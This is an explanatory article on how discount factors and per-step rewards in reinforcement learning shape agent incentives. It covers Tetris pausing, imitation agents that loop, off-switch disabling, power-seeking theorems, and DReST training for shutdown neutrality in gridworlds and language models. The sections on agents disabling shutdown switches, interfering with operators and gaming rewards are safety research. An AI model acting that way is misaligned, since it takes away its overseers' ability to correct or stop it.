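Suppose an agent receives a small reward c at every step, on top of the result z. Without a discount, its return is

G = z + c × T

A constant reward c at each step adds c × T to the undiscounted return of an episode that lasts T steps. A positive c therefore favours longer episodes, and a negative c favours shorter ones. If every episode has the same length, c × T is the same for every policy and doesn't affect how they rank.

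Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with a penalty of k for each step and no draws. A plan that wins with probability p and takes T steps on average then has an expected return of 2p − 1 − k × T. The agent will therefore give up as much as k/2 in its probability of winning for each step it saves.

Take the rush that wins 60% of games at step 500 and the slow plan that wins 70% at step 1,500:

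| Cost per step | Chance of winning the agent would give up to save 1,000 steps | Rush | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.0001 | 5 points | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.0002 | 10 points | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 50 points | −0.30 | −1.10 |

The agent switches to the rush once the penalty per step exceeds 0.0002. At 0.001 per step, it also gives up too easily. Fighting on for 500 steps lowers the return by 0.5, so the agent gets a higher expected return by losing at once if its chance of winning is below 25%. The textbook's maze penalty of −1 per step would be far too large here, because two extra steps would lower the return as much as turning a win into a loss.

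A per-step bonus reverses all this and gives the agent a real incentive to prolong the game. At +0.001 per step, an agent that could win immediately gains 1 by delaying the win for 1,000 steps. It would even choose to lose if losing took over 2,000 steps longer than winning.

The sign of the step reward matters because ending an episode is equivalent to receiving 0 at every later step, which is worse than receiving positive rewards and better than receiving negative ones. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case from earlier work, an agent whose rewards are negative everywhere except in a shutdown state, where they are zero. Its best policy is to shut down immediately if it can.

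### The paused game of Tetris

An agent may also prolong an episode to avoid a bad ending. The best-known example comes from a program that the computer scientist Tom Murphy wrote to play Nintendo games and presented in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013).

Murphy's program derived its goal for each game from a recording of a person playing. It looked for values in the console's memory that tended to rise and ranked them in a *lexicographic ordering*, in which a lower-ranked value matters only when the higher-ranked ones are tied, as with the digits of a number. It then tried button presses in a simulated console and kept those that increased the values.

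In Tetris, where falling pieces pile up until they reach the top, the program stacked them badly. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

The program searched ahead rather than learning from rewards, so it had no discount factor. But a reinforcement learning agent could have the same incentive. If losing scores −1 and everything else scores 0, playing on in a lost position returns −1, while pausing forever returns 0.

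With rewards of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no discounting (γ = 1), an agent that can pause the game forever should do so whenever its chance of winning is below 50%. At 40%, for example, playing on has an expected return of −0.2, while pausing forever returns 0. If a win is scored 1 and a loss 0, pausing never beats playing on. Without discounting, the two scoring schemes lead to the same choices as long as every game ends, but a pause button lets the agent keep a game from ending.

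An agent that pauses a game to avoid losing doesn't necessarily value a longer game. Quitting for a score of 0 would be just as good for it as pausing forever. But it does have a reason to delay, unlike the agent that could always win and never did, which was indifferent to waiting. The designer can remove the incentive by disabling the pause button or counting a stalled game as a loss.

### Imitators that loop or quit early

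Some agents learn their rewards from an expert's demonstrations. In *adversarial imitation learning*, a second network, the *discriminator*, takes a situation and an action as input and estimates the probability D that they came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a larger reward when D is higher.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that common reward formulas in adversarial imitation learning implicitly bias the agent toward longer or shorter episodes. Both formulas below use D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the expert. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so each extra step adds to the agent's total, while log(D) is always negative, so each extra step reduces it.

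Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent could instead go from state 2 back to state 1, then repeat the expert's route. The step back earns about 0, since the expert never took it. In Kostrikov and colleagues' calculation, the step from state 1 to state 2 earns about 0.3 and the step to the goal about 0.477. At γ = 0.99:

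- Expert's route: 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 = 0.77
- One loop first: 0.3 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.3 + 0.99³ × 0.477 = 1.06

The agent does better by looping. If the discriminator's rewards stayed fixed, looping forever would return about 15, and the direct route would be best only if γ were below about 0.73. In practice, the rewards change because the discriminator keeps learning as the agent changes.

Even a perfect discriminator wouldn't solve the problem. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers one that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. In the same three states at γ = 0.99, endless looping would have a discounted return of about 50R, compared with 1.99R for the expert's route.

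Always-negative rewards cause the opposite failure in tasks where the expert tries to survive, because the agent can limit its total penalty by ending the episode. A third reward formula, log(D) − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues report that it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert. Agents then often learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

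Kostrikov and colleagues tested how well an agent could do with the positive bias alone. They fixed D at 0.5 throughout, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and learned nothing from any expert. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop without falling, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also beat an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. An agent can therefore score well on such a task because it is rewarded for staying upright, even if it hasn't learned to imitate the expert.

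The same formula failed when the goal was to finish quickly. In two simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a block in as few frames as possible or push one block next to another. Even with 600 human demonstrations, agents trained on the always-positive reward didn't learn either task.

#### Giving the end its own reward

The correction was to stop treating the end of an episode as worth 0. Kostrikov and colleagues added an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If that reward is r_a, ending the episode adds

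γ × r_a / (1 − γ)

to the reward for the last action. If experts finish quickly, the demonstrations contain the absorbing state early on, and the discriminator can learn to reward reaching it. If experts survive for a long time, it can learn the opposite.

In the three-state example, suppose r_a is 0.3. Reaching the goal then brings an extra 29.7. The expert's route returns 30.2 and looping once first returns 29.9, so the agent no longer gains by looping.

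With this correction, agents quickly learned both robot-arm tasks from the human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues found that adding the formula above directly to the last reward was much less stable than having the agent learn from the absorbing states.

However, *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that the correction turns a task that ends into one that never does, and that it requires modifying each environment to include the extra state. Because the task no longer ends, it also needs γ below 1.

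### Patience and the off switch

If someone can switch an agent off, an episode may last longer only because nobody has done so yet. How much the agent discounts future rewards then affects whether it has a reason to resist being switched off.

Consider an agent that earns 1 for every step it stays on. If nobody ever switches it off, its return is 1/(1 − γ), which is the value that *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives to disabling the off switch in an example of this kind. Now suppose that someone will switch the agent off after 100 steps unless it first spends 10 steps, earning nothing, on disabling the switch:

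| γ | Return if it accepts shutdown | Return if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 63.4 | 90.4 |

The agent is patient enough to disable the shutdown switch when γ is above about 0.982. At lower values, it keeps working and lets the shutdown happen.

This agent's reward explicitly favours staying on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked whether agents with other rewards would also tend to avoid shutdown. They define a state's *power* as roughly the average reward per step an agent could collect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state has a random reward between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose the better of two places to stay has a power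 of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

A slightly bigger example shows where patience comes in. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown or walk through a corridor to a room with nine places, where it can stay in whichever pays best. All the rewards, including the one for being off, are random numbers between 0 and 1. Carrying on is better if

(1 − γ) × corridor reward + γ × best reward in the room

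is larger than the reward for being off. The corridor reward averages 0.5 and the best of nine averages 0.9, so carrying on is better with probability 0.5 × (1 − γ) + 0.9 × γ. This is 50% at γ = 0, where only the next step counts, 86% at γ = 0.9 and 90% as γ approaches 1. Most of the effect appears well before γ gets close to 1.

#### What the theorem requires

Turner and colleagues' result applies to environments with finitely many states, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. It assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy, that its rewards depend on the state it is in, and that shutdown is one of the states. It also requires that, of the two actions being compared, one leaves the agent with options that contain a copy of the options left by the other, once the states are relabelled.

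"Most reward functions" here refers to a comparison among the versions of a reward function produced by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of these versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. For example, if exactly one of ten final states gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, there are ten versions. An agent that maximises only the reward of its final state accepts shutdown in just one of them, the version that rewards being off.

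According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the theorem says that a state whose options include a copy of another state's options tends to have more power than that state at any discount factor γ below 1. A discount factor close to 1 matters for a separate result, that agents tend to head for larger sets of final states. Turner and colleagues state that result for agents that maximise their average reward per step, which is the limit as γ approaches 1.

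#### Trained agents aren't random draws

A designer picks one reward function rather than shuffling rewards at random, and training may produce a policy that isn't optimal for it. So even if nine of ten shuffled versions favour staying on, you can't tell from that alone whether a trained agent will. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that what policies "tend" to do seems to depend on prior beliefs about the rewards, and they leave the step from optimal to learned policies for later work.

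Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take that step. An agent sees only some situations during training. If two reward functions agree on those situations, they fit the training data equally well, even if they disagree elsewhere. Suppose one of them makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. Krakovna and Kramar swap the rewards of the shutdown state and a *recurrent state*, one the agent can keep returning to. The resulting reward function fits the training data just as well.

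As γ approaches 1, the discounted number of visits to the recurrent state grows without limit. If the agent returns every 10 steps, the discounted total is about 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999. With γ close enough to 1, an agent with the swapped rewards would avoid shutdown so that it could keep returning to that state.

This narrows the objection but doesn't remove it. The swap shows that the same data can fit both agents that avoid shutdown and agents that don't, but training isn't equally likely to produce every agent that fits the data. Experiments would have to show how often it produces one that avoids shutdown.

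### Training agents to be neutral about length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference about when someone shuts them down. He calls this condition *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST. A *trajectory* is one possible course of an episode. The agent may strongly prefer one 100-step trajectory to another, but it must have no preference between a 100-step trajectory and a 200-step one.

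*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. An agent with preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST) should therefore pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length. It can still prefer to finish its work early within a given length, and a designer can encourage this with an ordinary discount.

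#### How the DReST reward works

Thornley and colleagues train for this with a reward called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories*, or DReST. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row, and the reward for a given length shrinks each time the agent chooses that length. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the λ that controls how a learner uses its own estimates. Dividing by m makes a perfect short run and a perfect long run start out equally valuable.

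With two lengths and λ = 0.9, suppose an agent has chosen the long version in all of its first four runs. In the fifth run, a perfect long run earns 0.9² = 0.81 and a perfect short run earns 0.9^(−2) = 1.23. Over 32 perfect runs, different habits earn:

| Habit | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 15.9 |
| A coin flip each time | 32.7 on average |
| Strict alternation | 32.9 |

Alternating does slightly better than flipping a coin, so an agent that could count its runs would learn to alternate. Thornley and colleagues prevent this by making the runs look identical and giving the agent no memory of earlier ones. They prove that, under these conditions, any policy that maximizes expected total reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at each.

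#### What the gridworld experiments found

Thornley and colleagues tested DReST in small *gridworlds*, mazes of square cells containing coins. In their main example, a run ends after 4 steps unless the agent enters a cell with a shutdown-delay button, which adds 4 more. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

They measured the agent's *neutrality* and *usefulness*. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the fraction of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

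Ten agents learned with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to each coin's value. The ordinary agents almost always pressed the button and took the 3-point coin, with an average neutrality of 0.20 and usefulness of 0.94. The DReST agents pressed it about half the time, with an average neutrality of 0.99 and usefulness of 0.90. They became useful about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

DReST needs an estimate of m, which could be hard to obtain outside a gridworld. To test how much errors in that estimate matter, Thornley and colleagues stopped dividing by m and varied one coin's value from a hundredth to a hundred times the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the values differed by a factor of ten or less. But 0.5 is a loose standard, since an agent that picks the same length 89% of the time also reaches it.

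Each of these agents learned a single gridworld by heart. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on layouts they had never seen. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C:

| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.64 | 0.00 |
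| A2C, DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The ordinary agents were more useful than the DReST agents on the training layouts but less useful on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices kept the DReST agents from memorising the training layouts. The DReST agents' neutrality carried over to new layouts less completely than their usefulness did. A neutrality score of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time, although the same average over many layouts can come from different patterns of choice.

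*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a separate account of this work, notes that the usefulness measure judges an agent's performance relative to the episode length it chose. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that splits its runs evenly between the two lengths and always takes the best coin gets the maximum usefulness score but collects 3 on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 4.

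#### Will neutral agents pay to avoid shutdown?

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent may be safe even if it flips a coin over whether to press a delay button. Real choices rarely fix the length of an episode and usually just shift the probabilities of different lengths, which takes resources such as time or effort. They argue that it would be odd for an agent willing to leave the length to chance to spend resources on changing those probabilities. They derive this from several further assumptions about how capable agents choose, and call the argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

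Cullen and colleagues tested the prediction in a June 2026 post, *Towards shutdownable agents*, using two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained the models with DReST on questions where each answer determined the episode's length. They then offered a new kind of choice, in which a model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower expected score at every length. Doing so raised its expected score overall.

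Making long runs more likely can raise a model's average score even if it lowers the score of every run. Suppose short runs score 2, long runs score 10, and each is equally likely, for an average of 6. If the model gives up 1 point per run to make long runs 90% likely, the scores fall to 1 and 9, but the average rises to 8.2. A model that maximises its expected score should make this trade, and a neutral one shouldn't.

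| Model | Average probability of paying, before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Paying was both models' most likely answer to more than half of the questions before training, and to fewer than 1% afterwards. This is encouraging because the models had never trained on choices between probabilities, though a 30% chance of paying is still well above zero.

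Control questions complicate the result for Llama. In these questions, Cullen and colleagues made influencing shutdown improve the score at every length, so a neutral agent should do it. Qwen usually did, but Llama became reluctant even there, so it may have partly learned to avoid anything that affects shutdown. The study also compared the trained models with the same models before any extra training, so it doesn't separate the effect of DReST from that of fine-tuning on similar questions with an ordinary reward.

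An agent that is neutral about length might also create other agents. In the discussion below the post, a defender of the proposal concedes that POST alone doesn't rule this out if creating them helps at every possible length.

### Neutral about length or merely indifferent

An undiscounted win/loss agent also has no preference for length itself, but it is not neutral in Thornley's sense. If the attack wins 55% of games in exactly 40 steps and the defence wins 60% in exactly 200, the win/loss agent always defends. A POST agent chooses each plan part of the time, and wins 57.5% of its games if it splits them evenly.

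The two agents also respond differently to small improvements. If the attack and the defence both won 60% of games, the win/loss agent would be indifferent, and raising either chance to 61% would make it choose that option, whereas a POST agent would still choose at random. Thornley and colleagues call this lack of preference a *preferential gap*, as opposed to indifference. No single number, such as an expected return, can describe the choices of an agent with such gaps.

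The difference matters most when someone may stop the game. Suppose a full game lasts 200 steps and the agent wins 70% of the games it finishes, but there is a 30% chance that an operator stops play at step 100, in which case the agent scores 0. The agent can interfere with the operator to cut the chance of a stop to 1%, but doing so distracts the agent and lowers its chance of winning a finished game to 68%.

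- Leaving the operator alone: 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.28
- Interfering: 0.99 × 0.36 = 0.36

The win/loss agent interferes, even though it gains nothing from the extra steps themselves. A neutral agent compares the options at each length separately. If play stops at step 100, both options score 0. If the game runs to step 200, leaving the operator alone scores 0.40 and interfering scores 0.36, so the agent doesn't interfere.

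## What happens when agents for long games are trained with a discount?

Developers often train agents for long games with γ below 1 even when they care only about winning. A discount can make learning easier, and agents trained with one can still play extremely well. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, trained with a discount throughout.

### How a discount helps learning

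One benefit of discounting is that returns are less noisy. Suppose an agent earns a reward at every step, and chance adds or subtracts 1 each time. Over 2,000 steps, the undiscounted return has a standard deviation of about 45. With γ = 0.99 it is only about 7, because luck several hundred steps away barely counts. If a move brings a small benefit soon afterwards, the agent needs about 40 times as many episodes to detect it without the discount.

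*Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2022) measured how discounting affects the variance of the return in simulated robot tasks by running a fixed policy 20 times from the same start. The variance rose drastically with episode length when there was no discount, but stayed fairly low at γ = 0.99.

The argument that discounting reduces noise is weaker for a win/loss reward. The return is +1, 0 or −1 however long the game lasts, so its standard deviation can't exceed 1. In a game of fixed length, a discount shrinks the noise and the difference in expected return between good and bad moves by the same factor, so it doesn't make good moves any easier to identify.

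A discount also limits how errors spread. As with Shapley's stopping chance, each round of updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, a property called *contraction*. Reducing the largest error to a hundredth of its size takes at most about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 4,600 at γ = 0.999. There is no such guarantee at γ = 1.

A guaranteed end to the game partly substitutes for a discount. After one round of exact updates, the values one step from the end are correct, and after two rounds, so are the values two steps from the end. But a neural network makes new errors as it learns. If each update adds an error of 0.001, the errors can accumulate to 0.1 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1, they can reach 2 over 2,000 steps, which is the full difference between a certain loss and a certain win. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*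 (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) warns that undiscounted training can become unstable or diverge, particularly when an agent can return to earlier states.

The remaining benefit appears when an agent has little data or a poor model of its environment. An agent that has reached a position twice and won both times may wrongly treat it as a sure win. The further ahead it plans, the more of these lucky estimates it relies on. Lowering the discount factor from γ to γ′ changes the target of an update, which is the new estimate for the current position, to

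r + γ′V(s′) = r + γV(s′) − (γ − γ′)V(s′)

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next position. Going from γ = 1 to γ′ = 0.95 lowers a target of 0.80 to 0.76, but a target of 0.10 only to 0.095. Large estimates move the most. A *regulariser*, which is a penalty that discourages a network from fitting chance patterns in its data, can have a similar effect.

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several learning methods, lowering γ is exactly equivalent to adding a particular regulariser. In the paper's experiments, how much a lower γ helped depended strongly on the amount and distribution of the data. This benefit should matter less in self-play, where developers can generate more games if they have the computing power.

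### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" each try to destroy the other team's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted 7.5 times per second, or roughly 20,000 times per game. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) say their goal was to maximise the probability of beating professional players, but they trained the agent on a reward that also covered many events during the game:

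| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | The hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

They subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's, so one team's gain was the other's loss. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of game time that had passed. A barracks was therefore worth 3.6 at minute 10 and 0.78 at minute 40.

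This weighting was meant to offset the growth in heroes' power, which makes late rewards much larger in total. It does this for gold, because income rises during a game. But a barracks can fall only once, so the weighting makes destroying it early worth more than destroying it late, whatever the value of γ.

#### Raising the horizon

Berner and colleagues measured the horizon in game time by multiplying 1/(1 − γ) by the 0.133 seconds between actions. They raised it from 60 to 840 seconds (14 minutes) during training. OpenAI described a similar schedule for an earlier run, in which γ rose from 0.998 to 0.9997 and the half-life of a reward rose from 46 seconds to five minutes.

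| Horizon | γ | Weight of a win 10 minutes away | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.9978 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 180 seconds | 0.9993 | 0.036 | 0.0000003 |
| 360 seconds | 0.99963 | 0.19 | 0.0006 |
| 840 seconds | 0.99984 | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 1 hour | 0.99996 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

At the start of training, a win at minute 45 had almost no direct influence on decisions in the opening, so the agent had to learn those decisions from rewards for gold, towers and fights. Even with the final discount setting, the win kept only 4% of its weight in the opening.

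The horizon also differs from the stretch of play that the network learns from at once. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) notes that each update traced errors back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. The value estimates carried information about distant rewards back to earlier positions, a short stretch at a time.

Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with different horizons. Longer horizons gave higher win rates against the original agent, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), though the gains became smaller at the high end. They started from a skilled agent because they expected only skilled agents to plan long-term, so the experiment doesn't show that a beginner should train with a long horizon.

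Results from a second agent, Rerun, suggest that the last increase was unnecessary. Its horizon rose only from 180 to 360 seconds, yet Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. But Rerun had the advantage of training from scratch on the final version of the game, while OpenAI Five had to adapt to more than twenty major changes to the game and its own network.

Berner and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward only for the result and a horizon of one hour. This agent reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written program and 254 for the version that beat the champions. A gap of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The agent learned much more slowly than one with the full reward and a 180-second horizon. It also played the opening less effectively, though it learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

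The small experiment changed the reward and the horizon together, so we can't tell how much each one slowed learning. But its agent did learn a 20,000-step game from a win/loss reward with very little discounting, at least well enough to beat a simple program.

#### Early pressure and slow losses

Human players saw that early in training, OpenAI Five favoured large group fights over collecting resources for later. It often won in under 20 minutes if it gained an early advantage, but if it fell behind, it had no way to recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still attacked in groups when they had a large advantage, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind.

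These are observations of play, not results from an experiment that varied γ. A discount could encourage this pattern, since it gives an agent a reason to win sooner and lose later. But Berner and colleagues say the shaped reward probably influenced the agent's style, and an agent that is bad at recovering when behind would also win early or lose late.

The 24 major matches listed for OpenAI Five show the same difference. The median win took 25 minutes and the median loss took 46. This exaggerates the difference, because human teams surrendered in nine of the 19 wins, while OpenAI Five never surrenders. The agent could also win long games. Two of its three wins against the professional Team Lithium took over 48 minutes.

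Another behavior gives clearer evidence that short-term rewards made the agent play worse. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map. Berner and colleagues judged that this brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the team lost the resources elsewhere. They added a penalty for leaving assigned areas, although a later test suggested that it hadn't helped much.

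Berner and colleagues also discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised its win rate against the unchanged version to about 55%, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. They think training hadn't already produced this improvement because the shaped reward barely changed.

Discounting and reward shaping also made the agent's value estimates unusable as win probabilities. The developers instead trained a separate, undiscounted output to predict the winner and used it to choose heroes before a match. This gave them win probabilities without requiring γ = 1 in the agent's own objective.

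### Better results from the wrong objective

The tasks that Li and colleagues built give a cleaner comparison because designers and agents share the same basic reward, and only the discount differs. Each task lasts up to 2,000 steps, and the goal is the undiscounted return:

- **PointTSP.** A robot must visit 15 "cities" as quickly as possible. It earns 1 for each new city and, when it has visited them all, a bonus of 0.01 for every step left.
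- **TimedTSP.** Each city also has a deadline, and the episode ends if the robot misses one.
- **ColourMatch.** Visiting a place changes its colour, and the robot must make six places match.

Li and colleagues trained robots with PPO, which OpenAI Five also used, at γ = 0.99, 0.9975 and 1. Training with a discount produced higher undiscounted return in all three tasks, even though γ = 1 matches the real goal exactly.

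The trouble was in learning without a discount. Standard PPO predicts a single number for the return from each state. Li and colleagues changed it to predict a mean and a standard deviation, so that it adjusts its estimates more cautiously where returns vary widely. With this change, training at γ = 1 roughly matched the discounted version in two tasks and beat it in the third:

| Method | PointTSP | TimedTSP | ColourMatch |
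|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 23.48 | 14.15 | 16.45 |
| Modified PPO, γ = 1 | 23.36 | 16.19 | 16.33 |
| Zone-goals, γ = 1 | 24.24 | 21.95 | 18.95 |

The scores are average undiscounted returns. In Zone-goals, one policy chooses which place to visit next, with no discount, and another steers the robot there. The first policy therefore has to make far fewer decisions, but the method relies on the designers knowing which places matter.

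The robots trained with a discount did well on the discounted objective. In TimedTSP, PPO with γ = 0.99 had a discounted return of 1.12, compared with 0.91 for Zone-goals, even though Zone-goals had a much higher undiscounted return. In one layout where two cities were close to their deadlines, the modified PPO robots with γ = 1 went to those cities immediately, while the discounted ones went to the nearest city first and usually failed soon afterwards.

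In PointTSP, the discount even made robots take longer to visit all 15 cities. They reached the first few sooner than Zone-goals did but often left remote ones until last. A discount encourages robots to collect each reward early, which isn't always the fastest way to finish.

When training experience is limited, a discount may still be the better choice, because PPO with γ = 0.99 generally needed less experience to learn than the modified version with γ = 1.

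### How far apart the objectives can be

Yin and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the total return an agent can lose by learning discounted values. Part of the limit disappears if the agent learns those values perfectly. What remains is

2 × L × (1 − γ) × M × √ξ

where L is the longest possible episode, M is the largest value the agent can estimate, and ξ is a number of at least 1 that is larger when the training data covers possible situations less evenly.

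L × (1 − γ) is the episode length measured in effective horizons. At OpenAI Five's final γ, a game of 20,000 steps is 3.2 horizons long, and with M = 1 and ξ = 1 the limit would be 6.3. But if a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, no policy can be more than 2 better than another, so a limit of 6.3 guarantees nothing. The actual loss in performance could still be small, because 6.3 is only an upper limit.

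Their example of a severe conflict has a loop. An agent pays 1 to move from state A to state B. At B, it can pay another 1 to finish, or go back to A and receive a reward equal to γ. With γ = 0.99:

- Finishing has a discounted return of −1 − 0.99 = −1.99 and a total return of −2.
- Looping forever has a discounted return of −1. Its total return falls by 0.01 every time round, without limit.

The discounting agent therefore loops forever. Looping gives it a better discounted return because each penalty of 1 arrives one step after a reward of 0.99, and a discount factor of 0.99 makes the two cancel exactly.

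Yin and colleagues fix this by setting the value of the terminal state to 2/γ instead of 0. The discounted return from finishing then becomes −1 + γ, or −0.01, and the agent finishes. The total return in their analysis stays the same because the extra value is used only in the training objective.

The right adjustment to the terminal value depends on the task. If every step gives a reward of −1 and γ = 0.99, never finishing has a discounted return of −100. Any terminal value above −100 therefore makes shorter episodes better, which is correct when the goal is to finish in as few steps as possible. If every step gives a reward of +1, the terminal value must be below +100. Otherwise, finishing early can have the higher discounted return even though staying longer would increase the undiscounted total.

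When rewards vary, the conditions Yin and colleagues prove are much less practical. For a task with 1,000 states, no randomness and rewards between 0.5 and 1 per step, their formula at γ = 0.99 guarantees agreement only if the terminal value is below about −1.1 million. A less extreme value may work, but the theorem doesn't identify which, and a value this extreme would itself cause learning problems.

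In a win/loss game, adding the same terminal value to every result is equivalent to changing the reward coding. With a discount, this can reverse the agent's choice between a fast, risky plan and a slow, safer one. No single adjustment makes the agent choose correctly in every such comparison.

Their other method changes the rewards in recorded episodes. Suppose three episodes have total returns of 10, 20 and 30 and discounted returns of 5, 2 and 4. The method first reorders the discounted returns to match the order of the totals, giving 2, 4 and 5. It then widens small gaps between good episodes and spreads each episode's correction over its rewards. Yin and colleagues report that this made agents less sensitive to the choice of γ and improved results in long tasks.

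### The weight that policy gradients leave out

Many agents learn by a *policy gradient*, which adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that most increases its expected return. In practice, the usual discounted version of this calculation leaves out part of the formula. As *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2019), a paper by Nota and Thomas, sets out, the correct gradient is

E[Σ γ^t × ψ(S_t, A_t) × Q(S_t, A_t)]

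Q is the discounted return from step t onward after taking action A_t in state S_t, and ψ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. The outer weight γ^t appears because the objective discounts all rewards from the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a decision at step 500 gets a weight of only 0.007.

Practitioners commonly drop this weight but keep the discount inside Q. The agent then learns as much from late decisions as from early ones, but still looks only a limited distance ahead. This is sensible for a long game, because the correct discounted gradient would give the endgame almost no weight.

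If the agent could adjust its choice in each position separately, dropping the weight would mainly change how quickly it learned in different positions. But a neural network shares parameters between positions, so the omission can change what it learns. Imagine an agent that can't tell two situations apart and must choose either left or right in both. Right always earns 0. Left earns:

- +1 at step 0
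- −2 at step 100, followed by +3 another 500 steps later

At γ = 0.99, always choosing left has a discounted return of 0.28 from the start and an undiscounted return of 2, so left is better under both objectives. Without the outer weight, the update adds +1 for the first situation and −1.98 for the second, where discounting reduces the delayed +3 to almost nothing. The total is −0.98, so training pushes the agent toward choosing right.

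Nota and Thomas proved that the common update isn't the gradient of any objective. A gradient always points in a direction that increases its objective, so following it can't lead an agent in a loop back to the same parameters. An update that isn't a gradient lacks this guarantee, although it may still work well in practice.

*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests treating the common update as a biased approximation of the undiscounted gradient. It argues that practitioners rarely want to optimize the discounted objective in tasks that end, so restoring the missing weight would give them the correct gradient for an objective they usually don't want. On this view, γ affects how the agent learns to win, but the bias can make it neglect consequences far beyond the discount horizon.

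### How close to 1 is close enough?

The conflict between discounted and long-run objectives disappears in some tasks if γ is high enough. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates Blackwell's theorem that, in decision processes with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1.

The theorem holds because it is enough to consider policies that always make the same choice in the same state, and there are finitely many of these. As γ rises, any two of them can swap places in the ranking only a finite number of times, so above some value of γ the best policy no longer changes.

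The agent that Yin and colleagues describe loops however close γ is to 1, but this only seems to contradict the previous point. One of the agent's rewards equals γ, so changing the discount also changes the task. If that reward stayed at 0.99, the agent would stop looping once γ exceeded about 0.9967.

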